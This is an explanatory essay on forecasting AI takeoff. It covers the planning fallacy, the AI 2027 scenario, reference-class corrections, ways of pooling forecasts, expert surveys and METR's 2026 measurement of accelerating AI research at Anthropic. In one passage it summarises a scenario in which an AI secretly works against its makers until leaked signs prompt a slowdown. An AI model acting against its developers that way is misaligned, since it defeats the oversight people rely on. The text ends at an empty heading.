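Most people who publish takeoff forecasts are not building the AI themselves, and outsiders make different mistakes from the people doing the work. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish a short computer assignment. The students themselves predicted 5.5 days, the observers predicted 8.5, and the work took 6.8. Neither group was significantly more accurate. Between a third and three-fifths of the observers mentioned possible problems, compared with a tenth of the students.

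So the planning fallacy applies most directly to AI companies predicting their own research. A sceptical outsider may lean too far towards delay.

Reading an optimistic or pessimistic scenario can also skew outsiders' predictions. In the final experiment by Newby-Clark and colleagues, each observer read one person's scenario for filing a tax return and predicted when that person had filed it. Observers who read an optimistic scenario predicted 20 days before the deadline, when the true average was 11, and those who read a pessimistic one predicted 6 days before, when the true average was 13. They made these errors even though they had read the instructions and knew that the writer had been asked for an optimistic or a pessimistic story. A vivid account of a fast takeoff could influence readers in the same way, even if they are told clearly that it is only one possibility.

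Independent forecasters may also think like planners if they build their forecasts as a series of steps towards a goal. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters accepted in 2025 that, to the extent their timelines came from something like planning, they probably had a bias to correct.

Still, a takeoff would be very different from these experiments. The students worked alone for days or weeks, mostly towards a deadline, whereas a takeoff would involve thousands of people in competing companies and have no deadline. Newby-Clark and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to groups or to tasks without deadlines.

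### The year in *AI 2027*

Lifland told AXRP that the date in the *AI 2027* scenario was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making its takeoff half as fast, would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they changed little.

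The title therefore gave a year near the team's mode, which many readers took for a median. In an online discussion in autumn 2025, one reader made the opposite mistake, saying the authors had called the scenario faster than their mode. One of the authors replied that they had called it faster than their median, and that at publication most of their modes were around 2027 or 2028.

Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out in April 2025. If his most likely date was the middle of 2027 and his median was early 2030, a lognormal distribution with those values gives only about a 19% chance that the coder arrives before the middle of 2027. Someone with that forecast could sincerely call 2027 the most likely year and still think the coder will probably arrive after the middle of that year.

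Another commenter objected that if the authors kept asking what was most likely to happen next, and gave each step its most likely length, their date would be earlier than the true mode. The author answered that "mode" referred to the most likely year for the superhuman coder, not to a sum of the story's steps. This answer defends the starting date well. The criticism doesn't apply to the takeoff calculation either, because it drew the length of each gap from a whole distribution.

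The story itself is more vulnerable to this problem. The same author said that writing it involved both choosing what felt most likely at each point and keeping the overall course of events plausible. Lifland told AXRP that always choosing the most likely event would give a "degenerate" result. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any month leaves it out, yet there is a 52% chance that it happens at least once over two years. With ten independent kinds of such events, about seven occurrences would be normal, but a story that followed the most likely path each month would contain none. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few of these events.

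Leaving surprises out of a scenario makes progress look too smooth, but not necessarily too fast, because a missing event could be a breakthrough as easily as a war or a failed training run. A reader who plans around the scenario's monthly sequence will be less prepared than one who treats it as an example of what could happen.

The scenario also has a happier ending, which comes close to the preparers' best case. Signs that the AI is working against its makers leak to the press, a committee votes to slow down, and the company switches to a safer design that turns out to work. Lifland said the authors weren't confident that a few months would be enough. They tried to write an ending that allowed more time, but had trouble making the necessary politics realistic. If each of the three steps (a leak, a vote to slow down and a successful redesign) had even odds given the steps before it, a plan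 that needed all three would succeed one time in eight.

### Correcting for delay

Reference-class forecasting starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the plan for the present one. In the method described in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the forecaster chooses a class of past projects, arranges their results in a distribution, marks its median and extremes, and compares the new project with it. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), this moves the original best guess towards the class average and widens the forecast's range to match that of the class. For a rail project, planners would have to raise the usual cost estimate by 40% just to bring the risk of an overrun down to 50%.

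For AI, the difficulty is choosing the class. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) lists an earlier study of 42 software projects in which the median schedule overrun was only 6%. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) covers the schedules of 249 hydroelectric dams, of which 80% finished late and the worst took five times as long as planned. Here is what each class would do to a forecast of 12 months:

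| Reference class | Schedule overrun | Corrected forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software projects (median) | 6% | 12.7 months |
| Dams (median) | 27% | 15.2 months |
| Dams (mean) | 42% | 17 months |
| Student theses (mean) | 64% | 19.7 months |

AI research involves software, enormous buildings and ideas nobody has had yet, so each reference class resembles only part of it. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that reference class forecasting suits infrastructure particularly well because most such projects use well-known technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* concedes that the method may miss outcomes with no historical precedent, and a short takeoff would be one.

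Forecasters also have to apply any correction for delays to the right quantity. In a model that divides human research time by a speed multiplier, problems that would delay humans and AI equally should be counted only in the research time. Counting them again in the multiplier would exaggerate the delay. Raising every gap in the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast by 27%, the median overrun for dams, would lengthen its median takeoff from 13 months to about 16.5. Even that may be too much, because the dam overrun is measured against a single planned date, while the forecast's very wide ranges for those gaps already allow for long delays.

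A forecaster can instead include delays explicitly. Suppose each of five stages has a 20% chance of a setback, such as a failed training run or a security breach, that causes a delay of six months. Each stage will most likely have no setback, so a forecast that assumes the most likely outcome at every stage includes no delay. But if the setbacks are independent, there is a 67% chance of at least one, and on average they delay the takeoff by six months. Stating these assumptions lets other people dispute the 20% or the six months. The forecast still leaves out delays that nobody has thought of, which may be why projects overrun.

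The experiments suggest that asking people what would have to go wrong makes their predictions less optimistic only under certain conditions. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people ignored their own worst cases. Buehler and colleagues had more success in a study of 123 students with the same computer assignment. Students who only recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished were still too optimistic. Those who also described how they might end up finishing this assignment at their usual time predicted an average of 7.0 days and took 7.0.

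Their individual predictions were no more accurate, however. The average error was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had no such instructions, because more of them predicted finishing too late and fewer predicted finishing too early. The students would have been far too pessimistic if they had simply predicted their usual finishing time. A takeoff forecaster could follow similar instructions by taking a delay that affected earlier AI projects and working out how it would happen again in a named stage and how long it would last. This may correct a bias in one direction, but it is unlikely to make any one forecast precise.

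### When forecasters expected too much delay

AI forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be slower than it was. In 2022, one *AI 2027* forecaster had a median of about 2060 for human-level AI. Three years later his median was about 2031, partly because he had underestimated benchmark scores and AI's effects in the real world. He gave this as a reason for putting little weight on the general rule that projects take longer than expected. Adding the dams' 27% to the time remaining in his 2022 forecast would have moved it to about 2070, ten years further from his later estimate. Davidson also underestimated growth in computing power and algorithms in his 2023 model.

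This evidence is limited because it compares old forecasts partly with newer ones, which could themselves be too early. The forecasts have also missed in both directions. By late September 2025, AI systems had nearly reached the benchmark scores that *AI 2027* gave for August, so progress over those first months was roughly 25% slower than in the scenario. In 2026, most surprises came from progress being faster than expected.

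A correction towards delay is therefore safer for some parts of a takeoff forecast than for others. Building a data centre is much like the projects in Flyvbjerg's records, so forecasters should probably expect it to open later than the developer promises. A trend in AI abilities is less like a project because it does not depend on one plan working. Another company may succeed where the first one fails, and companies can spend more when progress slows. For a trend, forecasters can check whether earlier extrapolations were too fast or too slow and correct for that error.

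Where there is no such record, widening the range is safer than moving it. For example, a forecast with a median of 12 months and a 90% range of 4 to 36 months could keep its median and widen its range to 3 to 48 months. The hospital would then see a greater chance of a long wait, and the regulator would see a greater chance of having very little time.

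## Combining several methods and several forecasters

A model's output is rarely a forecaster's final answer. In April 2025, for example, Lifland's two timelines models gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030. He thought the models might rest on confused reasoning, use a poor framework or leave out important factors, and other models and rules of thumb also gave later dates. A forecaster who also uses other people's judgements has to decide how to combine them and how much each one adds.

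### From the model to the final forecast

Lifland adjusts the AI Futures Model's forecasts in both directions. In January 2026, his median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was a year and a half earlier. He thinks the model's takeoff is too slow, so his gap between the two dates was about three years shorter.

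Forecasters can also reserve some probability for being badly wrong. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs arrives after 2045. He explains in *My AI Opinions* that this is partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because some smart people expect AI to be a normal technology.

Such adjustments are hard to check. Lifland's April adjustment had an early test when corrections made after titotal's critique added more than two years to the model's median, bringing it close to his estimate of 2030. But if the years Lifland had added were an allowance for undiscovered errors, finding some of those errors should have reduced it. Instead, he moved his date for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, almost as far as the corrections had moved the model. He was also responding to evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down, so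 it isn't clear how much of the allowance he kept.

Giving a separate number for each reason to adjust a model's date would make the forecast easier to update. A forecaster who adds 18 months for errors in the model and 12 for slow chip production can remove the 12 if the chips arrive on time, but wouldn't know how much to remove from a single 30-month adjustment. Publishing the model's date next to the final one also lets readers score both when the milestone arrives, although one milestone is little evidence of whether the forecaster's adjustments usually help.

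### Pooling probabilities

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a takeoff in under a year at 10% and another puts it at 60%. The ordinary average is 35%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11, and a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives 0.41, which is a probability of 29%.

The two rules differ more when one forecast is extreme:

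| Forecasts | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% and 60% | 35% | 29% |
| 1% and 60% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 0.1% and 60% | 30% | 4% |
| 0% and 60% | 30% | 0% |

Lowering one forecast from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the ordinary mean, but a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, says the geometric mean is advisable only if extreme predictions should be taken at face value. He could not use it on a large survey of AI researchers because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves gave probabilities indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

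The ordinary mean is right when the numbers come from rival accounts and exactly one account is true, as with weights on rival equations. The case for the geometric mean of odds is that people's opinions are themselves evidence. Suppose two forecasters put the probability of a fast takeoff at 10% and 60%, and both then learn something that is three times as likely if the takeoff will be fast as if it won't. Their forecasts rise to 25% and 82%. The geometric mean gives 55% whether the forecasts are updated and then pooled, or pooled at 29% and then updated. The ordinary mean gives 53% if the forecasts are updated first and 62% if they are pooled first.

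This property is called external Bayesianity, and the forum discussion *Aggregating forecasts* treats it as the main theoretical argument for geometric pooling. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that when forecasters start from the same prior beliefs, geometric pooling can match what a Bayesian would conclude from hearing their opinions. Under standard assumptions, a weighted average of their probabilities can do this only in trivial cases.

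Both rules can still give estimates that are too close to 50%. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the takeoff will be fast. Each now says 80%. Together their evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but any average of 80% and 80% is 80%. Some forecasters therefore move the pooled figure away from 50% by multiplying its log odds by a factor, which they call extremizing. Satopää and colleagues found that factors from about 1.2 to 3.9 worked best in practice. Those factors would lower the pooled 29% to somewhere between 26% and 3%. Extremizing also uses 50% as the starting point, and nobody has a good reason to start there when forecasting the length of a takeoff.

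The empirical comparisons favour geometric pooling, but not conclusively. Seaver (1978) had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions, and the two averages performed about equally well. The individual probabilities all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two averages give similar answers. In two larger comparisons, the geometric mean of odds beat both the ordinary mean and the median. In one of them, which used questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the geometric mean of the probabilities did better still. That rule never gives a higher answer than the geometric mean of odds (it gives 24% in the first example), so it does well when forecasters tend to overestimate the chance that things will happen. Nobody knows whether takeoff forecasters overestimate or underestimate.

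### Pooling whole distributions

Averaging people's medians and ranges can hide their disagreement. Suppose one forecaster expects a takeoff of 6 months, with a 90% range of 3 to 12, and another expects 60 months, with a range of 30 to 120. Averaging each figure gives a median of 33 months and a range of 16.5 to 66, which neither forecaster believes. If both forecasts are lognormal and equally likely to be right, the takeoff has about a 30% chance of falling inside that "90%" range. Averaging the probabilities they assign to each length instead gives a 90% range of about 3.5 to 103 months.

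Taking the median forecaster's probability for each year, rather than the mean, also narrows the result. Adamczewski found this in every comparison, but he still used the median, mostly for convenience, and says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He is much surer that a summary should show how far people disagree. For example, the middle half of the researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that all human work would be automated by 2048.

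In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all their questions, individual experts' own uncertainty made up about half of the total variation and disagreement between experts made up the rest. If the variation follows a bell curve, a range that includes both would be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own range.

### Forecasters who think alike

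Averaging cancels errors only if people make different ones. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 forecasters are worth 1.9, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 are worth about 4.

Takeoff forecasters read the same METR measurements, use one another's models and often know each other, so their forecasts are likely to be highly correlated. If two people both say 80%, the right combined estimate depends on what evidence each has seen. If both relied on the same report, it may still be 80%, and extremizing to 94% would count the report twice. Combining methods, as the AI Futures Project did in November 2026, likewise helps only to the extent that the methods can fail for different reasons.

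### What the panels expect

Large panels reduce the influence of any one group of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the panel's first survey in 2025. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

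The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying through gives only a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

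The panel's median forecast for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. This suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of progress, at least on this measure.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, conducted in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. About 10% of those invited responded. The results were more than 18 months old when they appeared in September 2026, and the survey probably underrepresented researchers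 at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less.

### How much depends on the question

The same researchers gave a median of 2098 for machines that could do every occupation, 56 years later than for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for all occupations shouldn't be later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap in the previous survey partly to deployment, but the question, as Adamczewski quotes it, was only about when such machines "could be built". AI Impacts doesn't know why the difference is so large.

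Even the form of the question changes the answer. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their median answer was 20 years away. It asked the other half how likely this was by fixed dates, and their median was 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years.

Forecasters who use a looser definition of AGI can conclude that it has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews in which 22% of 103 researchers said AGI already exists.

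| What AI must be able to do | Who answered | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 22% say now; median answer 3 to 5 years |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, 2026 | 2034 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Nearly all non-physical professional work, at up to 5 times the cost | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
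| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. The expert panel's AGI wouldn't need to do physical work, which makes it easier to achieve than AI that can do every task, yet the panel forecasts a later date. Sarma and colleagues also find that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

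A survey can also collect percentages that are not probabilities. In its first surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. Even someone certain that progress will fall midway between two descriptions might answer 50% for each. The institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented the answers, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree.

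### Panels on the speed of takeoff

Most panels ask when AI will reach a milestone, and few ask how fast it will improve afterwards. An exception is METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be at least three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

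METR also asked both groups how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Such evidence would therefore remove most of the difference between the groups, but both would still consider the acceleration unlikely. These medians are only suggestive, because there were just 18 participants and some may have understood the question differently.

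Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of AI surpassing humans at every task, and 80% within 30 years. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI would gradually become an autonomous developer of AI, but disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth.

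### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such probabilities. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, concerns human extinction, but much of it applies to takeoff. They think forecasters can't justify a probability of AI extinction with past cases, a trusted theory or a personal track record. They also doubt that pooling helps, since forecasters may share the same biases, and people who think AI is powerful are more likely to study it.

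Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated for four months. The experts' median risk of AI extinction by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and few people changed their minds. Even a long track record wouldn't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never forecasts below 1%. Telling them apart with a standard scoring rule would take around a hundred million forecasts.

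That argument is weaker for takeoff, where people disagree about ordinary probabilities such as 10% and 60%. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% has a 99% chance of outscoring one who says 60% over ten similar, independent questions. But there may be only one takeoff. Forecasters can build track records by forecasting its parts, such as benchmark scores and chip production, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasting takeoff as a whole.

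Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a guess is not an explanation. They accept that private decision makers may find forecasts helpful. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that place a heavy burden on people who reject the forecast, such as a ban on releasing open models, and weaker against a government's own emergency planning.

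Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments could prepare for a fast takeoff the way defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies, without first agreeing on how likely it is. But no government can prepare fully for everything, so it still has to judge which scenarios to spend money on, and a decision to do nothing also reflects a judgement. Suppose an emergency plan costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion if the takeoff lasted less than a year. A government that rejects the plan on cost is acting as though the chance of such a takeoff were below 10%.

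The estimate doesn't always have to be precise. With forecasts of 10% and 60%, the plan is worth its cost under either pooling rule. If it cost $3.2 billion, the chance would have to exceed 32%, so the plan would be worth its cost under the ordinary mean (35%) but not under the geometric mean of the odds (29%). Officials would then do better to find out why the forecasters disagree than to argue about which average to use.

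## Revising the estimate when new measurements arrive

A new measurement can settle part of a disagreement between forecasters by ruling out some of the futures they considered possible. A forecaster who has run a Monte Carlo simulation can revise the estimate by filtering the runs. Each run already contains a value for the measured quantity, so the forecaster keeps only the runs that match the measurement and computes the new distribution from them.

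Here are ten invented runs. Each gives the speedup due to AI at two dates (1.2 means that progress is 20% faster than it would be without AI) and the date when a SAR arrives:

| Run | Speedup in May 2026 | Speedup in November 2026 | SAR arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | December 2026 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.8 | February 2027 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | April 2027 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | August 2027 |
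| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | December 2027 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | October 2029 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 2031 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 2033 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 2038 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 2050 |

The median date is November 2028, halfway between runs 5 and 6. Suppose a new measurement puts the November speedup at 1.7, and the forecaster keeps only the runs with speedups between 1.5 and 1.9. Runs 2 to 5 remain, and the median moves to June 2027. The forecaster drops the slow runs and also run 1, because its speedup had already reached 2.6.

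Now suppose a second measurement puts the May speedup at 1.2. Only runs 4 and 5 match both figures, and the median moves back to October 2027. The forecast becomes slower, even though the speedup rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, because the May figure rules out runs 2 and 3. Those runs climbed more steeply, from 1.05 and 1.1 to about the same level, and then reached a SAR within a few months.

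A strict cutoff works when the measurement is exact. When it is rough, the forecaster can instead weight each run by how probable the measured value would be if that run were correct. For example, if run 6 got a weight of 0.3 and each of the four matching runs got 1, the forecaster would keep a 7% chance that the wait lasts until October 2029.

Filtering also discards runs quickly. Two measurements left only two of the ten runs, too few to show a range. A real simulation has the same problem if few of its runs produced the measured value.

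### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important measurement of 2026 for takeoff forecasts came from METR, which examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to scores for unreleased models, past data on algorithmic efficiency, computing budgets, staff numbers and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

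The main public measurement, the 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out. Almost every version gave a figure near two, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

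METR's overall judgement is that the pace in October 2026 is twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), for well-specified tasks only. Most but not all of the staff who worked on the project held this view. METR had thought beforehand that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and a company would need a remarkable increase in its other inputs to make up for that.

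METR guesses that AI currently causes about 80% of the acceleration, but other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Some of the evidence METR could publish is that, as Rodriguez explains, the scores began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. A hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. Anthropic's researchers also said they found promising directions because they could have Claude try many ideas at once.

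Outsiders can check little of this, or of METR's tentative finding that no serious bottleneck lies ahead in the next 12 months. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would increase the danger by helping competitors go faster too. This reason is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

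### From twice the pace to a date

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They first estimated how much of the twofold speedup was due to AI, and put AI's part at a factor of 1.7. If causes multiply and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, its part is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Cotra's calculation suggests that the researchers themselves would have to work several times faster than that to produce such a gain.

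Three months earlier, even the fastest of the project's model forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%, based on the share of his simulation runs that reached it by then.

The project filtered its model for runs that matched, and set the result beside several simpler methods:

| Method | What it extends | Date for a SAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
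| Filtered AI Futures Model, November speedup only | The runs with a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model, May speedup added | The runs that also had 1.2 in May | Later than February 2027 |
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per index point | The growing effect of each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
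| Davidson's toy model | A loop in software alone, if it sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can handle | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because its surviving runs typically needed AI with good research taste to reach a speedup of 1.7 by November. In the median case, AI already chose and judged experiments as well as a median human researcher in September 2026. It then needed only a little more improvement to become a SAR, and automation kept speeding up the research. The simple extrapolation of taste usually starts from a lower level and leaves out further automation, so it gives a later date.

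But nobody measured that level of taste in this exercise. It was inferred because good taste is one of the few ways a run of the model can produce such a large speedup. If the speedup came from something the model understates, such as how much researchers gain from an assistant that can easily try many ideas, the filter keeps the wrong runs and the date is too early. That possibility is consistent with METR's interviews, in which staff said the speedup came mainly from AI assistance rather than AI working alone.

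Adding a speedup of 1.2 for May 2026 made the filtered forecast slower for the same reason as in the ten runs. The May figure implies that the real rise has been more gradual than in most simulations that reached 1.7 by November.

The simpler methods give different dates depending on the assumed shape of the curve. According to Rodriguez, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work end to end early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, still under human supervision. If the share rose from 1% in February to 25% in August and keeps rising by about 4 percentage points a month, it reaches 100% in February or March 2028. If it follows an S-curve, as adoption of new technologies often does, it reaches 95% by March 2027. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of late 2027 falls between these dates. Even at 100%, the work might not be good enough to meet the definition of a SAR.

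The labour-uplift method relies on staff reports, which may be exaggerated. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about 12 in October, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for an older model. If staff always report twice the true uplift, and uplift grows exponentially, it reaches any given level just one doubling later than reported. A growing exaggeration would cause a larger error, because it would make the estimated doubling time too short.

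METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

All seven rows give dates in 2027 or 2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, several depend on METR's interpretation of that data, and the taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the filtered model. An error in the estimate of Anthropic's pace would therefore move several of the dates together.

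### When the model gave the result a 4% chance

Filtering keeps the model and changes only which runs count. But a result that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster gave the existing model 80% weight and a rival 20%, and the chance of such a speedup was 4% under the existing model and 30% under the rival. Multiplying each weight by the matching chance gives 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the existing model and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the rival. The rival therefore has about 65% of the weight after the measurement, and its dates affect the combined estimate more than the existing model's filtered dates do.

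Lifland and colleagues looked for such a rival by changing the model's inputs and equations, but reached no strong conclusion about where the model had gone wrong. Their final forecasts are therefore judgements informed by all the methods, and METR's report influenced them most. They expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. They warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

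These figures can also be used to estimate how long takeoff will last. If one of the forecasters gives a 70% chance to a SAR before 2028 and a 50% chance to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) before 2028, they are giving a 71% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 if a SAR does, because TED-AI comes after a SAR in their model. They therefore expect the middle of the takeoff to take months.

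The change was large even for Kokotajlo, who in August had given even odds to a SAR before 2029. It was larger for Lifland, who in August had given even odds to an Automated Coder by January 2030. By November he expected a SAR, which is harder to build, more than two years before that date.

### The forecasters' earlier revisions

The same group had moved its dates the other way in 2025, partly because of corrections to its models. When the AI Futures Project first compared *AI 2027* with events, it estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It later raised that estimate to about 75%. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would take 31 months, until November 2027.

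By November 2026 the project judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario expected this level 24 months after publication, and Anthropic seems to have reached it after 19, so progress on this measure was about 126% of the predicted pace.

A scenario can be behind on one measure and ahead on another. The grades compare events with a range of predictions, while the five-month lead comes from an estimate of a single quantity inside one company, based partly on models that outsiders could not use. The grades will rise later if AI research is speeding up before the results reach the public, but the lead will disappear if METR overestimated AI's contribution, so neither figure should replace the other yet.

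Critics could reasonably ask whether forecasts that move later one year and earlier the next are worth anything. Some movement of this kind is what careful updating produces. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a SAR before 2028, and a 4% chance to a measurement so striking that it would raise this to 75%. For the numbers to be consistent, the absence of such a measurement must lower the forecast to about 28%, because

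0.04 × 75% + 0.96 × 28.1% = 30%

The forecast therefore usually falls by two points and occasionally jumps by 45. A forecaster could see small drops for months and still have been right to allow for the jump. Even if the revisions are consistent, the 30% could still be inaccurate, and a jump this large shows how much the forecast depends on evidence that only a few people can see.

### Who was surprised

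Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, told others that he had been seriously wrong. Rodriguez reports that he called METR's findings a big update towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, now thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year.

Mowshowitz was less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, and that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. He made only minor changes to his forecast, and thinks anyone who made major ones should ask what they got wrong before. His point about the earlier figures is a good one, because someone who had already updated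 on 1.5 in September and 1.7 for Haiku would have had little left to learn from 1.9. But those figures were a company's claims about itself, and METR's assessment was the first outside test of them with this much access.

These revisions are also not separate pieces of evidence, because Greenblatt, Shlegeris and the AI Futures Project were all responding to the same document.

### How much of the speedup is real

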